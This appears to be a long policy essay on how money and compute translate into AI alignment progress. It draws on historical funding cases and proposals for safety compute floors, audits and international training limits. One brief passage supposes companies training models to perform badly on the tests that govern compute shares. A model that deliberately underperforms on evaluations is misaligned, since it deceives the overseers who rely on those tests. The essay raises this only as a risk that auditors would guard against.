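A donor to alignment usually wants to know what happens when the field's total funding grows, so the studies of whole areas are the better guide. But if Longview paid for a project that Coefficient would otherwise have funded, the field would gain only if Coefficient spent the money it saved on other alignment work of similar quality.

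### How much goes into higher pay

Most research spending pays salaries, and the number of trained scientists changes slowly. A government that spends more therefore has to bid against other employers for many of the same people. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used US survey data on pay and found that government research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, particularly in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He thinks conventional estimates of what research spending achieves may therefore be 30 to 50 percent too high.

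According to Postrel's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), the data ran from 1968 to 1994. Electrical and mechanical engineers also gained, while civil, mining and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not. That pattern supports Goolsbee's explanation, because a general rise in engineers' pay would have reached all of them. Postrel writes that most of the money went into salaries, but Goolsbee claims only a significant fraction in his own summary.

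If a conventional estimate is that new funding produces 10 percent more research, Goolsbee's correction lowers the gain to about 7 or 8 percent. If the same proportions held for much larger increases, tripling a field's funding would produce 2.1 to 2.3 times as much research. The earlier example, which used a hypothetical 30 percent pay rise, is at the top of that range.

The patent studies can't detect this effect well. Azoulay and his co-authors compared medical research areas, and a pay rise across all of medicine would affect every area at once. Their elasticity may therefore overstate how much patenting would rise after a large increase in the whole NIH budget.

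Philanthropic money probably has little effect on pay for most alignment jobs, because the AI companies employ far more machine learning researchers and set the market rate. Goolsbee's finding applies better to the few people who can lead alignment research, and Resolution is already offering higher salaries to recruit them. Goolsbee also warned that government money raises costs for employers who receive none of it. Small alignment groups without a large grant could lose staff in the same way. Spending on compute avoids this problem as long as chips are easy to buy.

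### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

New money for alignment could also pay established scientists to move into the field. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured how much money this takes in medicine and concluded that the "switching costs of science are large." The NIH sometimes sets aside funds for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, and invites applications. Myers looked at which scientists applied, how far each topic was from their previous work, and how much money was on offer.

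Myers (2019), in *Scientist-led or mission-oriented*, estimates that it takes roughly $4 million of expected funding to get a scientist to change their work by 30 percent. Changes of that size are common, but $4 million is more than the NIH pays through any of its usual grants. The competitions he studied offered only $2 million to $3 million in total.

Myers explains in the study's appendix how small these changes are. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, a dengue vaccine would be an unusually close next project, and a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be an average one. The scientist would need four times as much expected funding to be willing to take on the average project instead of the close one, partly because of laboratory equipment, since single items often cost more than $100,000, and partly because of specialised knowledge.

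Interest in a competition depended far more on its topic than on its budget. Being in the top one percent for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

The move also tends to be temporary. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both differences faded after four to five years. This would matter little in a field that expects decisive events within that time, but a funder with a longer horizon would have to keep paying to maintain the effects.

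These costs may overstate the problem. NIH staff often used the competitions to fill gaps in neglected areas, which scientists may have been avoiding for other reasons. Myers also found that the competitions attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost.

The average award from the British Alignment Project is about $580,000, roughly a seventh of $4 million. A machine learning researcher who moves into alignment can keep the same chips, software and most of the same skills, and probably needs much less persuasion than a virologist. The change is greater for a mathematician or economist. Newcomers have the least to give up, which favours fellowships over grants that try to convert senior academics. But fellowships are slow to produce research leads, so funders who need them soon may still have to pay the higher price.

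### Why the same number of researchers may achieve less over time

Even a well-funded field may slow down as it uses up its easier discoveries. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the growth of several technologies with the research effort behind them:

research productivity = growth rate ÷ number of effective researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the number of effective researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so higher pay doesn't count as more research. The number of transistors on a chip grew about 35 percent a year from the early 1970s to 2014, but keeping up that rate took 18 times as many researchers at the end as at the start. For the US economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while productivity growth slowed, so the productivity growth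 per researcher halved about every 13 years.

This decline is different from the diminishing returns in λ, which describes what happens when more people work at the same time. Later discoveries can be harder however many people work on them, and this appears in the production function as a fall in k.

If output per researcher in alignment fell by about 5 percent a year, as it has in the US economy, a field growing by 21 percent a year would still increase its total output by about 15 percent a year. The decline would matter over decades, but much less over five years. It might not happen, because the field is young and researchers get better systems to study with each generation of AI models.

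The result also depends on measuring progress in percentages. A 35 percent increase in a chip's transistor count adds far more transistors today than it did in 1971. If progress in alignment instead means working through a fixed list of problems, a constant number of researchers could finish it.

### The 1976 fusion plan

Few research programmes have predicted how funding would affect their pace. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration, which soon became part of the Department of Energy, did so for magnetic fusion. Fusion releases energy by joining atomic nuclei, and a magnetic reactor holds the very hot fuel in place with magnetic fields. The agency's plan gave dates for a demonstration reactor at five levels of funding.

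| Funding level in the plan | Demonstration reactor | Years after the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum effective effort | 1990 | 14 |
| Accelerated | 1993 | 17 |
| Aggressive | 1998 | 22 |
| Moderately expanding | 2005 | 29 |
| Roughly constant budget | Possibly never | No date |

According to the plan, the strongest programme would take about half as long as the moderately expanding one. If both programmes required the same total progress, halving the time would mean doubling the progress made each year, which would take four times as many researchers if λ is 0.5.

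Congress never provided money on that scale, even though a 1980 law set the goal of a demonstration plant around 2000. In nominal dollars, the magnetic fusion budget reached about $470 million in 1984, then fell to about $240 million by 1996. Adjusted for inflation, spending has been below even the plan's lowest level for most of the time since the early 1980s.

Research continued on the smaller budget. In 1994 a reactor at Princeton briefly produced more than 10 megawatts of fusion power. In 1997 the European reactor JET produced 16 megawatts, though it used more than that to heat the fuel. Fifty years after the plan, no country has a demonstration fusion power plant.

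The reactor may be late because the money never came, as supporters of fusion often use the plan to argue, or because the physics and engineering were harder than planners thought. The record fits both explanations. Only the lowest funding level was really tested, and the plan came from people who were asking for the money. ITER, a much larger international reactor under construction in France, gives some reason to doubt the faster dates. Its members have committed tens of billions of dollars, yet its managers have moved the start of research from 2016 to 2034.

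Fusion resembles alignment in that nobody knew how long the main scientific problems would take to solve, and few people had the right training. Much of the work was also serial, since engineers had to learn from one machine before they could design the next. But fusion researchers could measure success directly, by comparing the energy that came out with the energy that went in. They also had no deadline comparable to the arrival of a dangerous technology, and they needed huge machines that took a decade to build, whereas an alignment experiment may take days.

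If an alignment organisation published a similar plan, funders could learn from it only by recording the budget actually received and the results at each stage. With only a final date, people could blame a delay on either the funding or the science.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

Congress set out to double the NIH budget in five years and raised it from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27.1 billion in 2003, or roughly 15 percent a year. Inflation in research costs reduced the real increase to about 70 percent. After 2003 the budget grew more slowly than those costs, so its real value fell.

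Grants became much harder to win. About 30 percent of applications succeeded in 2003 and about 20 percent in 2006, even though the budget was far larger than before the doubling. Universities had hired scientists and built laboratories expecting further growth, and the number of applications almost doubled in less than a decade.

Multi-year grants made the change more abrupt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency supports 400 four-year grants, so that 100 end every year and it can award 100 new ones. If its budget grows by 15 percent, it can support 460 grants, which allows 160 new awards that year. If growth then stops, new awards fall back to 100 the following year, a drop of almost 40 percent without any cut to the budget.

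In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen used this experience to argue for slower and steadier growth. They were especially concerned about young scientists, who had trained during the boom and began looking for grants after it ended.

The doubling's effect on the pace of medical discoveries is harder to measure, because research was also growing in other countries, computing and genetics were improving, and no similar agency had a flat budget for comparison. The elasticity of 0.44 suggests that 70 percent more real funding would raise patenting by about 26 percent, with much of the increase arriving ten or more years later. This figure extrapolates from small differences between areas and leaves out pay rises across the field.

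The effects of interrupting a grant are clearer. Tham, Staudt and their colleagues studied late renewals at laboratories that depended on a single NIH grant. When renewal arrived more than 30 days late, staff became about 40 percent more likely to have no job in the United States. About half of these people seem to have left the country permanently, even though the money eventually arrived in many cases.

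Larger disruptions in 2025 seem to have done similar damage. Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2026) cites a survey in which more than a quarter of NIH-funded researchers had laid off lab members and more than two in five had cancelled planned research. Courts reversed some of the grant terminations, but only 35 percent of those with cut or delayed grants said the money had fully returned by the end of the year. Researchers who had suffered losses may have been more likely to answer, so these shares could be too high.

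Alignment funding is growing much faster than the NIH budget did. The main risk may come when recipients need to renew their grants. Redwood's grant covers two years and Epoch's covers three, so both will probably need new money around 2028 or 2029, along with many other groups that expanded in 2026. If Coefficient's commitments stay level, those renewals could leave little money for newcomers now in training.

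The NIH was an established funder in a field with hundreds of thousands of trained people, so it could absorb new money more easily than alignment research, which has about 750 technical staff. Medicine also had no deadline. If alignment researchers have only a few years, a steady rise in funding is less attractive, because money held back to avoid a later shortage may arrive too late. Funders could accept rapid growth but reserve enough for grant renewals, or give notice well before they reduce support.

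### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of money making research go very fast. In 1942 the US Army took charge of the effort to build an atomic bomb, and the first test took place in July 1945. By the end of that year the project had cost about $1.9 billion, roughly $30 billion in today's money. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944.

Little of the Manhattan Project's money paid for research in the ordinary sense. About 84 percent went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced uranium and plutonium, and about 4 percent went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Money sped up the project mainly by paying for production before the research was complete, and for several methods of production at once. The managers didn't know which method of enriching uranium would work best, so they built plants for three.

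This spending reduced the need to try methods one after another. Suppose three methods each take two years to try, and only one will work. Trying them in sequence takes four years on average, while trying all three at once takes two. The parallel programme costs 50 percent more on average, because the sequential one can stop when it finds the right method. Alignment funders can copy this where researchers already know the main approaches, but not where they still have to invent one.

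The project also moved people quickly when a plan failed. In 1944, tests showed that plutonium from the Hanford reactors would set off a chain reaction too early in the simplest type of bomb. Los Alamos reorganised within weeks to work on a different design, implosion, and tested it a year later. The physicists were already there and worked for the same employer, so the directors didn't have to persuade each of them with a new grant.

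The Manhattan Project resembled alignment research in having a deadline and a shortage of trained people, but its goal was clearer. Everyone knew what a bomb had to do, the basic physics was understood by 1939, and the test in July 1945 showed immediately that the design worked. Nobody can yet describe an equally decisive test for an AI system more capable than people. The project also had the authority of a wartime government and could recruit university physicists whose ordinary work the war had interrupted, whereas alignment organisations have to compete with AI companies for staff.

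It is also a biased example, since people remember crash programmes that succeed. A single success can't show how often such programmes fail, or what the project would have achieved with half the budget.

In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied wartime research more generally, using the contracts of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the US agency that paid companies and universities for work on radar, medicines and other military needs. The agency's funding produced useful results within a few years and left behind lasting centres of research. Places that received more of this money produced more patents in the same technologies for decades after the war. But the agency had an advantage that alignment funders lack, because the armed forces could tell researchers what they needed and try the results in combat.

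### The limits on stem-cell funding

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Federal money could pay only for work on cell lines that already existed. Officials counted more than 60 of these, but only about 20 became available to researchers. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money. President Barack Obama removed the limits in 2009.

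Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern measured the effect in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012). They followed papers that built on the field's founding discoveries and compared the US share of this work with the US share in RNA interference, another new area of biology that the policy did not affect. US stem-cell research fell 35 to 40 percent below the level they expected without the policy.

Most of the shortfall occurred between 2001 and 2003. The recovery came from scientists at leading US universities and those with foreign partners. These groups could probably find other money, separate laboratory space or cells from abroad more easily than researchers at ordinary universities. In 2004, California voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research, and this money later replaced some of the missing federal support.

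The NIH budget was doubling during the worst years of the shortfall, so a field could fall behind even when its funder had plenty of money, because its researchers couldn't use the materials they needed. The equivalent for alignment would be a rule that prevented researchers from training or studying the most capable models, and more grants would do little to replace that access.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. The stem-cell limits applied to one source of money in one country, so researchers had more ways around them than an international restriction on frontier development would leave. The limits also restricted the research that scientists were trying to advance, whereas a rule that slows capability research could give alignment researchers more time. Stem-cell researchers had a clearer goal too, since they could test whether they had produced the type of cell they wanted. But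 like alignment, the field had few trained people, because scientists had first isolated human embryonic stem cells only in 1998.

### What the four cases imply

Only the NIH case gives a numerical elasticity, and it comes from research areas within the agency, not from the doubling of the agency's budget. The other cases show where money helped or failed to help, but they offer too few comparisons to measure the size of the effect.

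| Case | Elasticity of progress to money | Delay before effects appear | Harm from sudden changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion after 1976 | Unknown; planners expected a large effect, but nobody paid for a test | Decades, because each large machine takes years to design and build | Long-term plans lost their basis when the budget fell after 1984 |
| NIH doubling, 1998–2003 | About 0.44 for patents, probably less after pay rises across the field | Often ten years or more for patents | Severe for young scientists when growth stopped; interrupted grants drove some people out permanently |
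| Manhattan Project, 1942–1945 | Probably high for engineering with a known goal; no measurement | About three years | Small during the project, because directors could reassign staff at once |
| Stem-cell limits, 2001–2009 | Low where researchers lack access to essential materials | Output fell almost immediately and took about two years to start recovering | A shortfall of 35 to 40 percent, with the recovery concentrated among leading universities and international teams |

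## How to divide money and computing power while frontier development is restricted

A restriction on frontier development would free chips, researchers and money that AI companies now use to build more capable models. Gan calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, and that at least 73 percent went to research, model development, free users and Anthropic's own use. If that 73 percent share applies to the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in those six months, it comes to about $6.5 billion, more than three times the likely upper limit for philanthropic AI safety funding in all of 2026. Only part of that would become available, since free users and existing safety research would still need compute.

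Alignment research would have to compete for these resources. Companies would rather use the compute to serve customers, which brings in revenue. Security teams need people and chips to protect existing models, since anyone who stole them could carry on where the restricted companies had stopped. Governments need ways to verify that nobody is secretly training a larger model. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a plan from the US think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) estimate that barely 50 people worldwide work on verification technology, even on an optimistic count. Resilience measures, such as better defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks and engineered diseases, also cost money, but they could let society cope with more capable AI before a restriction becomes necessary.

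### Minimum shares of compute

The most specific proposal for dividing compute is the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026. The organization's staff spent about a week on it and call it tentative. In one of its four options, US law would require each frontier company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research.

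The safety requirement would start small and grow:

1. The government sets a safety compute floor of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies in effect spend it all on capabilities.
2. Companies publish the results of all work that counts towards the floor. They also publish the code, apart from approved exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.
3. Researchers who want to withhold more can appeal to outside auditors. The auditors see the full records and make sure that companies publish any capability advances.
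4. The government adjusts the rules until the work produces safety progress without too much capability progress.
5. It then raises the floor to about 25 percent.

A company could also meet the floor by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

Auditors would mainly check whether the company had published the work, so they wouldn't have to decide whether each experiment counted as safety research. That decision is often difficult, as the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback shows. Publication also makes capability research on this compute less profitable. Suppose a new training method costs $20 million to develop and would earn a company $50 million if it stayed secret. Once the company publishes it, competitors can use it too, and the company may not recover its costs.

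The customer requirement needs its own safeguards, because a company could ask a friendly customer to generate training data and send it back. The AI Futures Project proposes banning companies from buying AI-generated data from outside and from training on customers' data. Auditors with extensive access would check how the companies used their compute.

The proposal describes several of its own weaknesses. A company that has to publish its safety experiments may avoid using its newest code and algorithms in them, which makes the results less relevant to its best models. Safety research can also advance capabilities. In its projections, the AI Futures Project assumes that this spillover is equivalent to spending another 5 percent of compute on capability research, on top of the 5 percent that the rules allow.

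With fixed shares, most of the extra time also comes while models are still relatively weak, although the project's staff believe that time is more valuable later. If the government adjusts the shares based on test results, companies may train models to do badly on the tests. The staff think auditors could probably detect this.

If publication is the only check, a company could also fill its quota with easy experiments that teach little. Wentworth feared that large public grants would lead to this kind of waste. Independent researchers could judge a random sample of the published work, but the best judges would be senior researchers, whom the field already lacks.

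The AI Futures Project would ultimately prefer a limit on risk, such as 1 percent a month, with outside assessors estimating each company's risk. Companies would then have a reason to choose safer methods even if they cost more. But a limit on near-term risk may do little to encourage research that takes years, so a safety compute floor could still be useful alongside it.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

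OpenAI has shown how hard it can be to hold a company to a promised share of compute. In July 2023 it pledged to use 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to align superintelligence, over four years. It set up a team called Superalignment to do the work and disbanded it in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised amount.

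The wording of the pledge also allowed very different amounts of compute for alignment. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute in the first year and doubles its stock every year, which gives it 1,500 unit-years over four years. If it gives alignment 20 units each year, alignment gets 80 unit-years, or about 5 percent of the total. If it gives alignment only 20 unit-years, spread over the whole period, the share is just over 1 percent. A law would need to set the share as a percentage of current compute and specify how often companies must meet it.

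Companies would also need to record the purpose of each computing job as it runs, because auditors would otherwise have little to check. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". It has estimated that safety received about 6 percent of its research compute, but the estimate covers only one week and relies on best-effort labels.

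In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, with independent auditors and a board committee to oversee the controls. But according to Gan, the accord does not specify how much compute should go to safety research.

### Waiting for a risk threshold

Fist and colleagues propose that the government agree in advance on when to move resources, but move them only if AI research becomes dangerous enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would write guidelines with risk thresholds. A threshold might be an AI system finding an efficient way to break widely used encryption, or a series of incidents in which misaligned systems cause more than a set amount of harm.

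If AI research crossed a threshold, officials would consider moving compute and researchers from automated AI research to serving customers, new applications, safety, and resilience. The plan gives no percentages for this split. CAISI's guidelines would cover how to divide resources between capability and alignment research, how to move the researchers, and how to keep the companies commercially viable.

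This approach sacrifices little if the danger never arrives, and capabilities could still improve much faster than they do today. The drawback for alignment research is the delay. Training new researchers takes well over a year, but according to the plan, AI capabilities could accelerate quickly and with little warning. By the time officials agreed that AI research had crossed a threshold, the field might have too few people to use the extra compute.

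The two approaches could work together. The AI Futures Project wants the government and companies to test a minimum share of computing power for safety now, set at 5 to 20 percent. If that test produced useful research, crossing a threshold could trigger a higher minimum, with auditors and publication rules already in place.

### Research under an international agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, would limit training based on the number of arithmetic operations it uses.

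| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² | No approval or monitoring |

The agreement would also ban research that makes general AI systems more capable or undermines verification. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, even for alignment research.

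Small alignment experiments could continue fairly easily, because groups could keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and could carry out 10²² operations in roughly one to three weeks. Medium-sized experiments might be harder, because inspectors would check that they used only approved methods. An alignment researcher with a new training method might therefore have to wait for permission. A similar limit on access held back American stem-cell research.

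Alignment progress would help determine how long the restriction lasted. The possible conditions for lifting it include a strong alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems, and a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. A government that wanted the benefits of more capable AI sooner would have a strong reason to fund alignment research, since the money could shorten the restriction.

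*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, is also about a US–China agreement, but development continues at a slower pace. The AI Futures Project recommends this scenario rather than predicting it. The two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Data centres that train frontier models have to publish their work, including model architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Data centres that serve customers can keep their work private.

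This would give outside alignment researchers information that grants can't buy today. A supporter of the idea argues in Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* that "we could learn what's scary and stop doing that". The AI Futures Project is less keen on openness if the United States acts alone, because Chinese developers could use the published methods. Its proposal for US law therefore requires companies to publish only their safety research.

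Companies might also keep buying chips that an international agreement bars them from using for capability research. If the agreement collapsed, they could immediately use all those chips to build more capable models. *AI 2040*'s solution is to destroy compute built after the agreement if the agreement breaks down. Using the chips for alignment research in the meantime would be valuable, but it wouldn't remove this danger.

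The expected length of a restriction should also affect what funders buy. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could slow down alone for about a year at most before China caught up, whereas an international agreement could last years or even decades. One year is too short to train new researchers from scratch, so a funder would have to rely on compute and people who already know machine learning. If a restriction lasted ten years, training new researchers would probably be one of the best investments.

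### Who should give up the compute

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. His November 2026 working paper models one company from the point where AI automates coding to the point where it outperforms top human experts. At full speed, the company takes 18 months and uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. A regulator tries to minimise the chance that people lose control of AI, subject to limits on how much service customers lose and how long each capability milestone is delayed.

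More safety compute brings diminishing returns in the model:

speed of safety learning = ½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 0.05)

Here, s is the share of compute that goes to safety. Gan assumes that half the learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company also learns by studying its deployed models. Raising s from 5 to 10 percent makes learning 21 percent faster. Raising it from 5 to 25 percent takes five times as much compute but makes learning only 62 percent faster.

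The knowledge builds up over time and reduces all later danger:

danger = danger without safety knowledge × e^(−S)

S is the stock of knowledge, and each increase of about 0.7 in S halves the danger. The total danger over the 18 months gives the probability of catastrophe.

Taking compute from customers immediately reduces the services they get but doesn't change the pace of AI development. Taking it from capability research slows development, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability but also exposes people to each level for longer. In Gan's main example, the benefit of the extra time is larger than the harm from longer exposure, and safety compute taken from capability research reduces danger by 25 percent more than the same amount taken from customers.

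Delaying development harms customers much more if they can use capability research's half of the compute as soon as development finishes, because the delay then deprives them of a large increase in service. The table compares small additions to safety compute in Gan's main example, where safety already has 14.8 percent of the compute and customers have 35.2 percent. Losses and reductions in danger are in the model's own units.

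| Source of extra safety compute | Reduction in danger | Cost in customer services | Reduction per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3.3 | 39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the compute it frees | 4.1 | 66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use none of it | 4.1 | 37 | 0.111 |

In this example, taking compute from customers loses less value than taking it from capability research if customers can use more than 63.5 percent of all compute once development finishes. Below that level, the reverse is true. The result can also change when a regulator asks for a larger sacrifice, because customers value each remaining unit of compute more as they lose service. It also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64 percent of compute, since taking a little from such a large share causes less delay.

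Gan thinks Anthropic's 2026 accounts put the company in that last group, so its extra safety compute should come from capability research. But his figure of at least 73 percent for uses other than serving paying customers includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64 percent.

### Spending early

Gan advises spending on safety early partly because customers lose less when the company has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them. In the best plan he tested that doesn't cut capability research, safety's share of compute starts at more than a third and falls to 5 percent halfway through the capability gains.

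The AI Futures Project would do the opposite, starting near 5 percent and rising to 25, because auditors and companies need to test the publication rules before applying them to a large share of compute. Testing the rules before the dangerous period begins would allow for both.

Gan's timing also depends on his assumption that a given share of safety compute is equally productive throughout. The pattern could reverse only if productivity rose at least 3.2-fold as AI became more capable. A rise that large is plausible. In the earlier example, a year of alignment work became four times as productive, which exceeds the minimum but might still not be enough to reverse the pattern.

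In the model, this early plan lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Devoting a constant 14.8 percent of compute to safety would lower it only to 58 percent. If the starting probability is 25 percent, the early plan lowers it to 14 percent. In both cases, the plan roughly halves the cumulative hazard Gan assumed at the start.

Gan's model is more useful for comparing plans than for forecasting risk. The 75 percent comes from an illustration by the AI Futures Project, whose staff say they are highly uncertain about how hard alignment is. Gan set the productivity of safety research using another judgment from that illustration, that good regulation could reduce the 75 percent to around 40 percent. He also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms the top experts. In a version where the danger continues, the constant plan leaves a 99 percent probability of catastrophe.

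Gan's equations can also give a rough idea of what the AI Futures Project's shares would achieve. If capability research falls from 50 to 5 percent of compute, development takes 33 months instead of 18, and the company accumulates about three times as much safety knowledge by the end. If spillover from safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, development takes 28 months and the company accumulates about 2.5 times as much. Auditors could therefore gain almost five months by keeping spillover low.

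### Whether the field could use a quarter of the compute

A 25 percent floor would be very large compared with the field today. Anthropic was spending about $18 billion a year on computing and infrastructure in early 2026, so its floor alone would be about $4.5 billion a year. Safety currently gets about 6 percent of the company's research compute, and therefore less than 6 percent of its total compute, so the floor would more than quadruple that share.

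If Anthropic spent the whole $4.5 billion on research agents at $22 an hour, the price in the spring trial of Claude agents, it could run about 23,000 agents around the clock for a year. That is 31 agents for each of the roughly 750 people in technical AI safety. Each person, working a 40-hour week, would have to check about 130 hours of agents' work every hour. That might be possible when a computer can score the results, but not when an experienced researcher has to decide what they mean.

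Some safety work could use more compute without many more people. Researchers could repeat an experiment on larger models, or train the same model many times to see whether a method works reliably. Companies could also use AI to monitor other AI systems as they work. A floor of 5 or 10 percent could probably support useful work like this soon, while 25 percent would need more people to decide which experiments are worth doing.

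Capability research is the obvious place to find those people. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to restrict. If 1,000 of them moved into alignment and were as productive as the people already there, the field would grow from 750 to 1,750. With λ at 0.5, yearly progress would be about 1.5 times as great.

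A fair number of company staff also appear willing to slow down. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a July 2026 letter asking the US government to help develop the tools to pace automated AI development. Signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs, and the signatories may include people who don't do research. But a safety compute floor would let researchers change topic without leaving their employer or losing their shares, so they would sacrifice less than by joining a nonprofit.

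Capability researchers who moved to alignment could keep using most of their skills, but they would need help choosing problems, and few mentors can provide it. Companies could ease the shortage by moving whole teams and adding one experienced alignment researcher to each.

Jobs in alignment could also make the restriction easier to enforce. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, partly to keep them from selling their skills to other countries. Capability researchers with well-paid alignment work would likewise have less reason to join a secret project abroad.

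### A public budget of $1 billion a year

Suppose a government spends $1 billion a year on safety during a two-year restriction, about as much as Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. The table shows two ways to divide the money. Fist and colleagues recommend at least $84 million a year for CAISI and $80 million for a system that detects new pathogens early. The other amounts are illustrative.

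| Use of the money, $ million a year | If people are scarce | If compute is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, including tests and audits | 84 | 84 |
| Technology to verify the restriction | 100 | 100 |
| Early warning of new pathogens | 80 | 80 |
| Security for alignment groups that study sensitive models | 86 | 86 |
| Pay for researchers who move into alignment | 300 | 80 |
| Training, mentors and research managers | 120 | 40 |
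| Compute for alignment researchers outside companies | 130 | 480 |
| Reserve for salaries after the two years | 100 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The first four lines are the same in both plans because the restriction requires them. Verification gets only $100 million because so few people work on it. A good cluster of chips for testing verification methods might cost tens of millions of dollars, so that budget would pay for one or two clusters and some research grants.

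If people are scarce, $300 million could double the field by paying for 750 researchers at $400,000 each, including overheads. With λ at 0.5, yearly progress would rise by a factor of 1.4. Most recruits would have to be experienced, since anyone who started training after the restriction began would finish near its end. The reserve would reach $200 million after two years, enough to employ 500 of the researchers for a third year. That would soften the kind of funding drop that hurt young scientists after the NIH budget stopped growing.

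If compute is scarce, $480 million could pay for almost 22 million agent-hours a year at the earlier price, or about 2,500 agents running around the clock. Researchers could instead spend it on their own experiments. The plan would add only 200 researchers, who would raise yearly progress by a factor of about 1.1, not counting the effect of the extra compute.

A safety compute floor would weaken the case for the second plan. Even a 5 percent floor at Anthropic would be worth about $900 million a year, nearly twice what the government would spend on compute in that plan. The government could require companies to donate part of their floor to outside groups, then spend more of its own money on people. It would have more reason to buy large amounts of compute if there were no floor, or if companies kept all the safety compute for their own staff.

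The government wouldn't have to commit to either plan for the full two years. It could fund the budget lines the plans share first and use a few months of smaller grants to see what holds up research. More of the remaining money should go to compute if researchers with approved experiments are waiting for chips, or to people if there aren't enough of them to interpret finished experiments.
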